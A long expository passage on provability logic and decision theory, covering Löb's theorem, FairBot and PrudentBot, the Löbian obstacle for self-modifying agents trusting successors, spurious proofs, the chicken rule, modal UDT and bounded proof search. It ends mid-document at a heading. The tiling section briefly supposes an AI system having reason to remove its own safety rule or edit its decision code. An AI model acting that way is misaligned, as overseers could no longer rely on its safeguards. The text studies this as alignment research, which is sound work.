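PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against CooperateBot. The second condition needs the stronger theory because FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA can disprove that claim, so it could also prove it only if PA were inconsistent. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to Con(PA), which PA can't prove.

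The fixed-point theorem lets us calculate how any two programs of this kind will act against each other, and Barasz and colleagues wrote software to do so. They also proved that PrudentBot's test against a third program is necessary. A program that considers only whether its opponent provably cooperates with it can't cooperate with FairBot and also defect against CooperateBot, because PA proves that both cooperate with it.

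No program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can be written to punish any feature of a program's code. Barasz and colleagues also stressed that the setting is artificial because it assumes perfectly reliable exchange of source code and potentially enormous computations. In games with several good outcomes, programs like these still face the bargaining problem of choosing one, which Löb's theorem doesn't solve.

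### The obstacle to trusting a successor

Löb's theorem helps two FairBots cooperate, but it makes it harder for an agent to trust its own reasoning. Suppose an agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that uses the same theory and the same rule. To approve the plan, the agent has to prove that the successor's actions will be safe. It knows that the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe, so it needs to prove, for each action the successor might take:

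□(the action is safe) → the action is safe.

By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves that the action is safe, then it is safe" only if T already proves that the action is safe. The agent would have to check each of the successor's possible actions in advance, but the reason to build a faster successor is that it can find plans the agent has not thought of.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, explain that a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them has no motive to change them over time. Tiling matters for AI systems that can rewrite their own code, because a safety rule is of little use if the system has reason to remove it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also required that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do,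 which they called the Vingean principle.

The obvious repair, adding to T a collection of axioms that say "whatever this theory proves is true", produces an inconsistent theory when "this theory" refers to the new theory, including the added axioms. The new theory proves □A → A for every A, so by Löb's theorem it proves every A.

An agent can instead build a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let PA₁ be PA + Con(PA), let PA₂ be PA₁ + Con(PA₁), and so on. Suppose "safe" means that the system never issues a certain harmful command. This is a negative prediction, and a consistent theory's negative predictions are always correct. PA₅ proves that PA₄ is consistent, so an agent that uses PA₅ can approve a successor that uses PA₄. That successor can approve one that uses PA₃, and so on down to the fifth successor, which uses PA itself. Any successor it approves in this way must use a theory weaker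 than PA. Each generation can therefore prove less than the one before, although we would usually want successors to be at least as capable as the original.

Some constructions avoid this loss of strength. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two from earlier work. Each gives an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. But some constructions that preserve strength suffer from the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is for some agent eventually to press a button. Each agent can prove that its successor will ensure the button gets pressed, and so decide not to press it itself. If every agent does this, the button never gets pressed.

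The 2013 paper suggests another repair, in which the second agent can think but not act. The first agent then only has to accept the second agent's judgement that a particular action is allowed, and the paper develops formal systems that can handle this more limited trust. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change. The drawback is that the machine could not freely improve the part that acts.

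Another option is to change the logic of belief. The proof of Löb's theorem needs all three facts about □, so a logic that allows self-referring sentences can avoid the theorem only by dropping or weakening at least one of them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when we add such sentences, and proposes two logics that do not. This option applies only to agents whose beliefs are not the theorems of a theory like T, because "T proves" satisfies all three facts whichever logic we use for belief.

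An agent might also do without proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers an algorithm that estimates quantities from arguments that fall short of proof. Such an estimator would trust itself if it changed its estimate on learning that a good argument for a claim exists, before seeing the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this kind of self-trust, but the paper says that investigating the idea properly would require a much clearer picture of how such an estimator works.

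Demski and colleagues replace proof with expected utility, following Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In their simplest result, an agent chooses its whole policy at once, deciding in advance what to do after every possible observation. If its expected utility depends only on how it behaves, and not on whether it modified itself to behave that way, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could do equally well by choosing the resulting behaviour from the start. But this hardly counts as trusting a successor, since the agent has already made all of its successor's decisions.

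Demski and colleagues then consider an agent that chooses each action separately, without knowing how it will choose in other situations. This is closer to the original problem, but such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, and it would do better to modify itself into an agent that chooses a whole policy. They can prove that the agent has no reason to modify itself if they assume that such problems never arise. They find this unsatisfying because the agent's trust in itself then depends on what they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

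## Agents that act against proofs about their own choices

An agent that chooses by proof can go wrong even if it makes only one choice and never builds a successor. Suppose the agent knows its own source code and a program that describes its world. For each action a, it looks for a proof in T of "if I do a, I get u", where u is an amount of money. It then takes the action with the largest u.

In formal logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So if T proves "I do not do a", it also proves "if I do a, I get u" for every payoff u. All these statements are true, but the agent cannot use them to learn what would happen if it did a. A spurious proof is a valid proof about an action's result that relies only on the fact that the agent does not take that action.

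This problem arises for every agent that runs as an ordinary program and halts. T can prove what the agent does by checking its run, and can therefore prove what it does not do. It is then true that a different choice "would have caused Santa to appear", as Vladimir Slepnev put it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011).

### Choosing between $5 and $10

The standard example is an agent that can take either $5 or $10. The wiki page *5-and-10* gives an informal version of the mistake. The agent knows that it always takes the larger amount, so it reasons that if it took the $5, $5 would have to be the larger amount. It therefore takes the $5.

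Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how a formal version arises. The agent has a provability oracle and follows these instructions:

```
for each action (take 5, take 10):
    for each amount u, in a fixed order:
        if T proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets u":
            record u for this action and go on to the next action
take the action with the larger recorded amount
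```

Suppose that the agent asks about $5 first for "take 5" and about $0 first for "take 10". T can then prove each of these lines:

1. The agent records $5 for "take 5".
2. If T proves that the agent takes 5, then T proves that it does not take 10.
3. If T proves that the agent does not take 10, then T proves "if the agent takes 10, it gets $0".
4. If T proves "if the agent takes 10, it gets $0", then the agent records $0 for "take 10".
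5. If the agent records $5 for "take 5" and $0 for "take 10", it takes 5.

Together, these lines show that if T proves that the agent takes 5, then the agent takes 5. By Löb's theorem, T proves that the agent takes 5. So T also proves "if the agent takes 10, it gets $0". The agent records $0 for "take 10" and takes 5.

Everything T has proved is true. The agent takes 5, and the statement about taking 10 is true because the agent does not take 10.

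The argument depends on the order of the agent's questions. Lines 1 and 4 go from "T proves this" to "the agent records this", which is valid only because the agent asks about that amount first. The order is in the agent's source code, so proofs in T can use it. Benson-Tilsen points out that these steps can't work for every order, because the agent could then prove in the same way that it takes 10.

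The order doesn't have to look contrived. Suppose that, for both actions, the agent checks amounts in increasing order from $0, and takes 5 if the recorded amounts are equal. If T proves that the agent does not take 10, the agent records $0 for "take 10" and at least $0 for "take 5", so it takes 5. By Löb's theorem, T again proves that the agent does not take 10. If the agent instead takes 10 when the amounts are equal, the same argument shows that it takes 10. This is the right choice, but the agent records $0 for "take 5" and would do so however much that action paid.

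Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs threaten agents of this kind. cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, gave a worked example. (cousin_it is Slepnev's username.)

### The chicken rule

An obvious repair is to ignore any action that T rules out and choose the best of the rest. The agent also needs a default, say taking 5, in case T rules out every action. If T proves that the agent takes 5, then T rules out taking 10, so the agent takes 5, either because it is the only action left or because it is the default. T can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem T proves that the agent takes 5, and it does. The argument doesn't depend on the payoffs, so the agent would take 5 even if the alternative were a million dollars. Vladimir Nesov objected to a similar proposal because it lets the theory determine the agent's choice without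 any reason based on consequences.

Nesov's solution was to have the agent immediately take any action that T proves it will not take. Nesov first stated the rule as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Researchers call it "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If T is sound, it cannot prove that the agent will avoid an action, because the agent would then take that action and the proven statement would be false.

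Slepnev used the rule in a model of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. UDT evaluates a choice by what follows if the agent's algorithm makes that choice, including the effects on copies and predictions of the algorithm. The agent's instructions are:

```
1. for each action a, in a fixed order:
       if T proves "the agent does not take a": take a and halt
2. for each action a:
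       find an amount u such that T proves
           "if the agent takes a, it gets u"
       if there is no such u: give up
3. take the action with the largest u
```

Step 1 is the chicken rule. Step 2 finds a payoff for each action, and the agent gives up if T cannot settle one of the payoffs. Step 3 chooses an action. Like FairBot, the agent needs a provability oracle. T can still prove things about the agent, because arithmetic can express the oracle's answers, which are facts about what T proves.

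### The agent takes one box

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000 in box 1. It puts $1,000,000 in box 2 if it predicts that the agent will take only box 2, and otherwise leaves box 2 empty. The agent then takes either box 2 alone ("one box") or both boxes. In Slepnev and Nesov's version, the predictor predicts the agent's action by running the agent's program:

```
run the agent to get a prediction
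put $1,000 in box 1
if the prediction is "one box": put $1,000,000 in box 2
run the agent again to get its action
if the action is "one box": pay the contents of box 2
otherwise: pay the contents of both boxes
```

The agent's program mentions the world's program and the world's program runs the agent, which the recursion theorem allows. If T is sound, the agent takes one box. The proof has four steps:

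1. The chicken rule never applies. If it did, the agent would take an action that T had proved it does not take, and T would not be sound.
2. T proves "if the agent takes one box, it gets $1,000,000" and "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets $1,000". Both follow from the world's program, because two runs of the same agent give the same result.
3. T proves no other amount for either action. If T also proved "if the agent takes one box, it gets $42", the two amounts would contradict each other, so T would prove that the agent does not take one box. Step 1 rules this out.
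4. The agent therefore finds $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both, and takes one box.

The chicken rule matters in step 3. Without it, the agent might find the $42 first. The rule ensures that T proves only one amount for each action, so the order of the search in the agent's second step makes no difference.

The agent doesn't need to know where its copies are. If someone rewrites the world's program so that the prediction is hard to recognise, the agent still takes one box as long as T can prove the new program equivalent to the old one, because T then proves the same conditionals. The same proof shows that the agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

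### How much we have to assume about T

For the diagonal program D, T only had to be consistent, because T can verify D's run. An agent with an oracle may act on the answer "no, T does not prove this", which T cannot verify. So T might wrongly prove that the agent avoids an action and still be consistent, because it never proves that the agent takes it. Slepnev originally wrote that the rule would make the theory inconsistent, but changed the post to say "unsound" after a reader called Misha pointed out the mistake.

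Consistency is still enough to rule out a proof in T that the agent does not take the first action it checks. Suppose there were such a proof. T would then prove that this proof exists. Since the agent makes no earlier check, T would also prove that the agent takes the action, so T would be inconsistent.

The second action is different because the agent reaches it only if T does not rule out the first. Suppose T proves that the agent does not take the second action. T also proves that this proof exists, and therefore that the chicken rule applies to one of the two actions. Since T has ruled out the second, it proves that the rule applies to the first. But by the argument in the previous paragraph, T also proves that this can happen only if T is inconsistent. So T proves its own inconsistency, and T₁ = T + Con(T) is inconsistent. If T₁ is consistent, then, the rule never applies to the second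 action, as a reader's comment on the post also showed.

An agent that follows the chicken rule can choose badly if it uses the theory PA + not-Con(PA), which proves its own inconsistency but is consistent if PA is. Suppose such an agent faces Newcomb's problem and checks "one box" first. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, the theory proves that it contains a proof against taking one box, and therefore that the chicken rule makes the agent take one box. So it also proves that the agent does not take both boxes. The oracle reports no proof against taking one box but reports a proof against taking both, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

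The same argument shows that a third action requires the consistency of T₂ = T₁ + Con(T₁), a fourth requires the consistency of the next theory, and so on. If T is Σ1-sound, all these theories are consistent. The proof that the agent takes one box uses soundness only to show that the rule never applies, so Σ1-soundness is enough for that proof too.

### Possible actions and the models in which they happen

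If T is sound, the chicken rule ensures that T cannot rule out any action. So by the completeness theorem, each action happens in some model of T, even though the agent's actual choice is fixed. T can still prove what follows from each action, because "if the agent takes a, it gets u" is a theorem when the agent gets u in every model of T where it takes a.

We can work out exactly what the agent does in different models. For Newcomb's problem, the result depends on which action the agent checks first:

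| In a model where | "One box" checked first | "Both boxes" checked first |
|---|---|---|
| T is inconsistent | one box | both boxes |
| T is consistent but T₁ is not | both boxes | one box |
| T₁ is consistent | one box | one box |

In the first row, T proves everything, so the agent takes the first action it checks. In the second row, T proves its own inconsistency, and the agent takes the second action, as it did with PA + not-Con(PA). In the third row, the chicken rule doesn't apply and the agent chooses by payoff.

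The table also shows that T can never predict the agent, but some stronger theories can. T₂ proves that T₁ is consistent, so it proves that the agent takes one box. If the agent checks "both boxes" first, T₁ can also prove this, because it excludes only the first row.

### Agents as formulas of arithmetic

Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, replaced the programs and the oracle with formulas of PA, and wrote out the proofs in full. PA can express "PA proves this", so a formula can describe an agent that no computer could run. The diagonal lemma lets the formula refer to itself. Nisan's agent chooses whether to cooperate or defect:

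1. If PA proves that it cooperates, it defects.
2. If PA proves that it defects, it cooperates.
3. If PA proves that it gets a if it cooperates and b if it defects, for some a greater than b, it cooperates.
4. Otherwise, it defects.

In Nisan's Prisoner's Dilemma, two such agents get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. The two agents have the same definition but different positions in the game, so they are different formulas, and PA has to prove that they act alike.

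PA does this with the same three cases as the table. If PA is inconsistent, both agents defect by line 1. If PA is consistent but PA + Con(PA) is not, both cooperate by line 2. In the remaining case, suppose one agent cooperates by line 3. Cooperating yields 1 or −1 and defecting yields 0 or 2, so cooperating can be better only if it yields 1 and defecting yields 0. PA has therefore proved that the other agent acts the same way, so the other agent's line 3 applies too, and it also cooperates.

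So PA proves that the agents act alike, and therefore that cooperating yields 1 and defecting yields 0. If PA + Con(PA) is consistent, both agents cooperate. Nisan's original proof used Löb's theorem, but Slepnev thought the theorem should not be needed, and Nisan later posted the proof above. Nisan also proved that the agents get the better outcome if we swap the roles of the two actions in the game. This took more work because the agent's definition treats the actions differently.

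The proof needs both agents to check the actions in the same order. If only one agent checked "cooperate" first, the two would act differently in every model where PA is inconsistent, so PA could not prove that they act alike, even though the chicken rule never applies to either agent in practice. We can avoid this by giving both agents the same order, but an agent can't choose how someone else wrote its opponent. Agents that cooperate by Löb's theorem, such as FairBot, are less sensitive to such differences.

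### Asking about the best outcome first

The agent that took $5 had no chicken rule, but changing the order of its questions could also have prevented its mistake. Benson-Tilsen studies similar agents with any finite number of actions, in worlds where the payoff depends only on the action and T can prove the payoff of the action the agent takes. For each action, such an agent records either the true payoff or the first amount it asks about, because T proves a wrong amount only if it also proves that the agent won't take the action, and then it proves every amount.

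Suppose that, for each action, the agent first asks about an amount higher than any it could really get. If T ruled out an action, the agent would record this impossible amount for it. The agent would then take that action or another with the same record, and in either case T would have proved something false, which a sound T cannot do. So a sound T rules out no action, and the agent records the true payoffs. Asking about the impossible amount first has the same effect as the chicken rule.

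The agent can also start with the highest amount that is actually possible. T may then rule out some actions, but this does no harm, because the agent then takes an action for which it has recorded the highest amount and, if T is sound, gets that amount. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other choice of first questions guarantees these agents the best available action whatever the payoffs are.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe an even simpler agent:

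```
for each outcome, from best to worst:
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "if the agent takes a, this outcome follows":
            take a and halt
take the first action on the list
```

Modal UDT is the version of this agent in the provability logic GL. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The agent would therefore stop in the first round and take an action for which PA proves the best outcome. This must be a different action from the one PA ruled out, and it does lead to the best outcome. Soares and Fallenstein say that this result follows from PA's consistency, but the argument also uses PA's soundness. A consistent but unsound theory such as PA + not-Con(PA) can rule out the action that the agent then takes.

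Modal UDT solves the choice between $5 and $10. If it first checks the option of taking the $10, PA proves that this pays $10, so the agent takes it. If it first checks the option of taking the $5, it takes the $5 only if PA proves that it doesn't, and PA cannot prove this if PA is consistent.

Slepnev's *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals* illustrates the idea with an offer of chocolate. The agent says yes if PA proves "if I say yes, I get chocolate", and otherwise says no. If saying yes brings chocolate, PA can prove this, so the agent says yes. Suppose instead that only saying no brings chocolate. Then "if I say yes, I get chocolate" is equivalent to "I do not say yes", so the agent says yes exactly when PA proves that it does not. This is one of the four rules for using an oracle that we solved with GL. If PA is consistent, the agent says no and gets the chocolate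 in this case too.

In Newcomb's problem, Slepnev's agent first searches for a proof that one of its actions gets it the contents of both boxes, then for a proof that one gets it the contents of box 2 alone, and finally for a proof that one gets it the contents of box 1 alone. It takes one box. Since the provability logic GL is decidable, an algorithm can compute what such an agent does, and by Solovay's theorem the answer agrees with Peano arithmetic (PA).

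Unlike the explicit rule, this order of questions does not always prevent PA from proving what the agent will choose. In the case where saying yes brings chocolate, PA proves that the agent says yes. It therefore also proves the spurious conditional "if the agent says no, it gets chocolate". This does not hurt the agent, which already gets the best outcome, but it means we can't use PA's conditionals to determine what would have happened if the agent had said no. *Third-person counterfactuals* traces a gap in an optimality proof for modal UDT to modal UDT's lack of an explicit chicken rule.

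Soares and Fallenstein found a more serious failure when they used their procedure to judge a different agent. Suppose the actions High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the agent always chooses Low. PA proves that the agent does not choose Medium, so it also proves that if the agent chooses Medium, it gets 3. If the procedure checks Medium before High, it concludes that Medium is the agent's best action. The procedure works for an agent that uses it to choose because that agent reacts to proofs about itself, which a fixed agent does not do.

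*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* avoids the chicken rule in another way. Its agent spends a limited time searching for proofs of "if I do a, I get at least u", then takes the action with the highest u it finds. If T is sound, the statement proved about that action is true. In Newcomb's problem, a long enough search finds a proof that taking one box pays at least $1,000,000. The agent must therefore take an action with a proven minimum at least that high, and only taking one box can pay that much. A spurious proof of a low amount does no harm, because the agent keeps the highest amount it has found.

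This agent needs its time limit. Suppose instead that it used an oracle to consider all the amounts that T proves, and reported an error if there was no highest one. If T proved that the agent reports an error, T would rule out every action and therefore prove every amount. There would then be no highest amount, so the agent would report an error. T can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem T proves that the agent reports an error. The agent therefore does report an error and never chooses an action.

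### A conditional that is misleading without being spurious

The chicken rule ensures that T doesn't rule out any action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* shows that T's conditionals can still be a poor guide. In its example, action 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent and $0 otherwise, and action 2 pays $5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets $10", and otherwise takes action 2. Since PA is consistent, action 1 seems clearly better.

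But PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets $0". Suppose that the agent takes action 1 and does not get $0. Then:

1. PA is consistent, because otherwise action 1 would pay $0.
2. The agent took action 1, so PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets $10".
3. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it proves that the agent takes action 1, and therefore that it gets $10.
4. The agent can get $10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.

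Lines 1 and 4 contradict each other by the second incompleteness theorem. PA can carry out this whole argument, so it proves that action 1 pays $0. The agent takes action 2 and gets $5.

PA reaches its conclusion because the agent takes action 1 only in models where PA is inconsistent, and in those models action 1 pays $0. The conclusion does not rest on a proof that the agent avoids action 1. If PA had such a proof, it would also prove "if the agent takes action 1, it gets $10", and the agent would take action 1. Modal UDT makes the same choice if it checks action 1 first. It also takes the worse action when action 1 pays $0 if PA proves that the agent does not take it, and $10 otherwise.

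The explicit chicken rule doesn't remove the problem. Whether Slepnev and Nesov's agent gets $5 or $10 can depend on the order of its two checks, even though neither check ever succeeds. If the agent uses PA and checks action 1 first, it takes action 1 in every model where PA is inconsistent. PA therefore can't prove that action 1 pays $10. It proves that action 1 pays $0, and the agent takes the $5. If the agent checks action 2 first, it takes action 2 in all those models, and takes action 1 only in models where PA is consistent. PA then proves that action 1 pays $10, and the agent takes action 1.

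One reply is to give the agent a stronger theory. PA + Con(PA) proves that action 1 pays $10, so an agent that uses it takes action 1. More generally, if the payoff provably depends only on the agent's action, and not on what anyone can prove about the agent, modal UDT takes the best action once we add enough consistency axioms to PA. But for each stronger theory we can write a problem in which the payoff depends on that theory's consistency, so no single theory is strong enough for every problem.

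Another reply is that a world that pays agents according to what a theory proves about them is unfair. Every agent does badly in some world designed to punish it, such as one that pays only agents with different source code. Slepnev accepted that the agent with the chicken rule works only on "fair" problems, roughly those in which the action alone determines the payoff, and admitted having no strong argument that the model captures this class correctly. In some unfair worlds the agent gives up, which at least shows that something is wrong. But in the $10 problem it finds exactly one amount for each action, with no sign that one of them is misleading.

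The counterexample paper attributes the problem to the direction of the reasoning. The agent's search determines its action, but the proof goes backwards from the action to the success of the search, and from there to PA's inconsistency. In a causal diagram, we can work out what would happen if a variable had a different value by cutting the links from its causes, so that only its effects change. The paper concludes that we don't yet have a good equivalent of this method for logical facts.

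### Is the rule only a patch?

Benson-Tilsen objects that an agent with the chicken rule seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. The agent does lose the ability to predict its choice in T, but it can still prove what follows from each option, which is what it needs to choose. A stronger theory can predict the choice. Some loss of this kind may be unavoidable for an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, since no other choice of first questions guarantees the best action for the agents in Benson-Tilsen's theorem. Benson-Tilsen takes this as a reason to study agents that don't know every consequence of their beliefs.

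Benson-Tilsen also leaves open whether an agent that could edit its own code would delete the rule. Modal UDT has no separate rule to delete, but it could still change the order of its questions, so part of the problem remains.

An agent may also learn about its choice indirectly. Suppose T proves that a predictor expects the agent to take $5 and that the predictor is always right, without first proving anything about the agent. Then "the agent takes $10" contradicts T's theorems, and a spurious conditional about the $10 follows. The chicken rule covers this case if the agent has an oracle, because T also proves that the agent does not take the $10, and the oracle reports this however long the proof is. The problem is more serious for an agent that can only search short proofs, because the proof about the predictor may be short enough to find while the proof about the agent is too long.

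The most basic objection is that the chicken rule prevents one kind of contradiction without explaining what "if I did a" should mean. Nesov first thought that the rule might provide a general way to construct the hypothetical worlds in which an agent acts differently, since it gives a consistent theory for every action. Nesov later judged this less interesting, because replacing the agent with an equivalent program whose output T cannot predict gives a similar result. But this replacement requires finding every place where the world depends on the agent, which is the problem the construction should have solved. The chicken rule makes the agent unpredictable to T wherever it appears, so nobody has to find its copies. Soares and Fallenstein value proof search for the same reason, but they doubt that logical implication is the right way to formalise such conditionals and think it possible that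 no satisfactory general method exists.

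## Limited proof search and predictors with limited time

An agent with a provability oracle cannot run on a real computer, which has to stop searching at some point. If a program checks only proofs up to a certain length, longer proofs don't affect its output, so T can predict that output.

### A diagonal program that always halts

Choose a whole number N. The program R_N searches T's proofs as D does, but gives up once it has checked every proof with at most N characters:

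```
for each proof P in T with at most N characters, shortest first:
    if P proves "R_N does not output n" for some number n:
        output n and halt
    if P proves "R_N outputs n" for some number n:
        output n + 1 and halt
output 0 and halt
```

R_N always halts, because there are only finitely many texts with at most N characters. If T is consistent, then:

1. R_N outputs 0.
2. T proves that R_N outputs 0.
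3. Every proof in T of "R_N outputs n" or "R_N does not output n", for any n, has more than N characters.

To prove (1), suppose the search found a proof. R_N would then halt with an output that makes the proved statement false. T could verify this finite run, so T would be inconsistent. The search therefore fails, and R_N reaches its last line. (2) holds because T can verify the run, and (3) holds because the search would have found any shorter proof.

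D searches only for negative predictions, since every positive prediction implies negative ones. R_N has to search for both kinds, because deriving "R_N does not output 8" from "R_N outputs 7" adds a few characters, which could make the proof longer than the limit allows.

We can estimate the length of a proof that writes out the whole run. With 256 possible characters, R_N has about 256^N texts to check, which is more than 10²⁴⁰ for N = 100. If verifying each check in T takes a million characters, the whole proof has about 10²⁴⁷ characters. So the shortest proof that R_100 outputs 0 has at least 101 characters and at most about 10²⁴⁷.

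This estimate assumes that R_N reuses its memory, which keeps each snapshot short. If a program keeps using new memory, the snapshot after k steps may contain about k symbols, and writing out the whole run may take around k² symbols. A comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes this point about proofs that follow a Turing machine step by step.

### Proofs shorter than the run

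For a simpler program, T has a proof that is far shorter than the run. The program A_N looks for a proof of only one statement:

```
if T has a proof of "A_N outputs 0" with at most N characters:
    output 1
otherwise:
    output 0
```

If T is consistent, A_N outputs 0, and every proof that it does so is longer than N characters, for the same reasons as before. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a program of this kind, AntiBot, to show that proving that a search has failed can require a longer proof than any the search covered.

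Let Con(T, m) be the statement that T has no proof of a contradiction with at most m characters. T can derive A_N's output from a statement of this form:

1. Suppose T has a proof of "A_N outputs 0" with at most N characters.
2. T can check this proof, and so prove that A_N outputs 1. One example of a proof is enough, so T does not have to follow the whole search. The check takes at most p(N) characters, where p is a polynomial.
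3. Together, the two proofs give a contradiction in T with only slightly more than p(N) characters.
4. So if Con(T, m) is true for an m slightly larger than p(N), A_N's search fails and A_N outputs 0.

This argument can be written as a short proof in T, so any proof of Con(T, m) gives a proof of A_N's output that is only slightly longer. A proof of A_N's output needs more than N characters, so a proof of Con(T, m) needs roughly N. In terms of m, this is at least m^ε for some fixed ε > 0. Harvey Friedman proved this lower bound in 1979. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) describes the proof, which uses the sentence "I do not have a T-proof of length at most n". This sentence corresponds to "A_N outputs 0".

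Friedman also asked whether T has proofs of Con(T, m) whose length is polynomial in m. Pudlák showed that many theories do, including PA and Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory. His proof uses the same method that PA uses to prove the consistency of each of its finite parts. The method works here because a proof with m characters contains only formulas of limited complexity.

PA therefore has a proof of A_N's output whose length is polynomial in N, although A_N's search covers about 256^N texts. When N is 100, even N⁵⁰ is 10¹⁰⁰, while 256^N is about 10²⁴⁰. This argument does not carry over directly to R_N, because given one proof about R_N, T would still have to prove that R_N does not find a different one first.

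The lower bound is a finite form of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it implies the original theorem. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) gives the derivation. If T proved Con(T), we could prove Con(T, m) for any m by substituting m into the general statement, which adds only about as many characters as m has digits. For large m, the proof would be shorter than m^ε, contradicting the lower bound.

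Now suppose A_N searches the proofs of the stronger theory T₁ = T + Con(T). If T₁ is consistent, T can still prove that A_N outputs 0 by writing out the run. But Pudlák reports a conjecture that if one theory proves the consistency of another, the weaker theory has no polynomial-length proofs of the stronger theory's bounded consistency statements. If this is true, no polynomial in N bounds the length of T's shortest proofs that A_N outputs 0. A proof of the conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

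### A race between a program and its predictor

R_N can contradict every prediction from a search of T's proofs up to length N because it has time to run that search. The same argument works for any deterministic predictor. Suppose a predictor P₁ reads a program's text and always names an output within 1,000 steps. A program q₁ can run P₁ on q₁'s own text and output something other than what P₁ predicts, so P₁ is wrong about q₁.

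Suppose it takes 10 steps to simulate one step of another program. If q₁ needs 500 steps to build its own text and change the answer, it halts after 500 + 10 × 1,000 = 10,500 steps. A slower predictor, P₂, can run q₁ to the end and report the result, which takes 105,000 steps. But P₂ has its own opponent, q₂, and so on:

| | What it does | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | predicts programs by some fixed method | 1,000 |
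| q₁ | runs P₁ on q₁ and outputs something else | 10,500 |
| P₂ | runs a program for up to 10,500 steps | 105,000 |
| q₂ | runs P₂ on q₂ and outputs something else | 1,050,500 |

So every predictor with a time limit gets some program wrong, although for any program that halts, there is a predictor that gets it right. Complexity theorists use a version of this argument to prove the time hierarchy theorem, the result that some problems can be solved in a given amount of time but not in much less.

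For a wide range of running times, neither argument applies. P₁ can simulate at most 100 steps of another program, and a program needs about 10,500 steps to be sure of contradicting P₁ by simulating it. If a program runs for 5,000 steps, neither can finish simulating the other. P₁ may still predict the program's output by a shortcut, such as seeing from its text that it counts to 4,000 and then outputs 3.

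The program also has to know which predictor it faces. Vladimir Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) describes this kind of defiance as a tool agents could use against any predictor they can simulate in enough detail. A predictor that predicts only what it can prove would then make no prediction, rather than a false one.

### Nesov's finite diagonal step

The chicken rule uses an oracle to stop T from ever proving what the agent will do. An agent without an oracle needs this protection only until it decides. If we know how long the agent will take to find the proofs it needs, we can limit the rule to that period.

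In Newcomb's problem, it needs the proofs that one box pays $1,000,000 and that both boxes pay $1,000, which use only the world's program and not how the agent chooses. Nesov uses three limits:

- L is the length of the longer of these two proofs.
- N is the number of steps in which the agent can check all proofs up to length L.
- M is the larger number of steps in which it can check all proofs slightly longer than 2L.

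In outline, the agent's instructions are:

```
1. search T's proofs for M steps:
       if one proves "the agent does not take a": take a and halt
2. search T's proofs again for N steps:
       record the first amount proved for each action
3. take the action with the larger recorded amount
```

Suppose L is 1,000 characters and joining two proofs takes 50 more. The search in step 1 then has to cover proofs of up to 2,050 characters. Now suppose step 2 could find a spurious proof, at most 1,000 characters long, of "if the agent takes one box, it gets $0". Joining it to the proof that one box pays $1,000,000 would give a proof of at most 2,050 characters that the agent does not take one box. Step 1 would have found this proof, or an earlier one like it, and the agent would have done what that proof ruled out.

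Nesov assumes that T is sound, so that cannot happen. It is enough for T to be consistent, because the agent is now an ordinary program that halts, so T can verify its run. The agent therefore records the right amounts and takes one box.

With this protection, the agent spends almost all its time making sure that it cannot predict itself. It has to check about 256²⁰⁵⁰ texts in step 1 and about 256¹⁰⁰⁰ in step 2, and both are too many to check in practice.

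A reader called endoself raised a more basic objection. The limits are part of the agent's source code, so increasing N may lengthen the proofs about the agent and therefore increase L. For some agents, no N may be large enough. Nesov accepted that this was possible. In the Newcomb example L does not depend on N, but in general we need an L that is still long enough after we have used it to set M.

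Whether such an L exists depends on what the proofs must include about the agent. If they only need to quote its text, a suitable L is easy to find. We can write the limit in the text as a numeral, such as "2,050 characters", so doubling it adds at most one digit to each quotation. But if the payoff depends on how the agent's search proceeds, a proof may have to trace the search. Every increase in the limit could then lengthen the proof by more than the increase, and no limit would be large enough for the agent to find the proof.

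### A strong agent and a weak predictor

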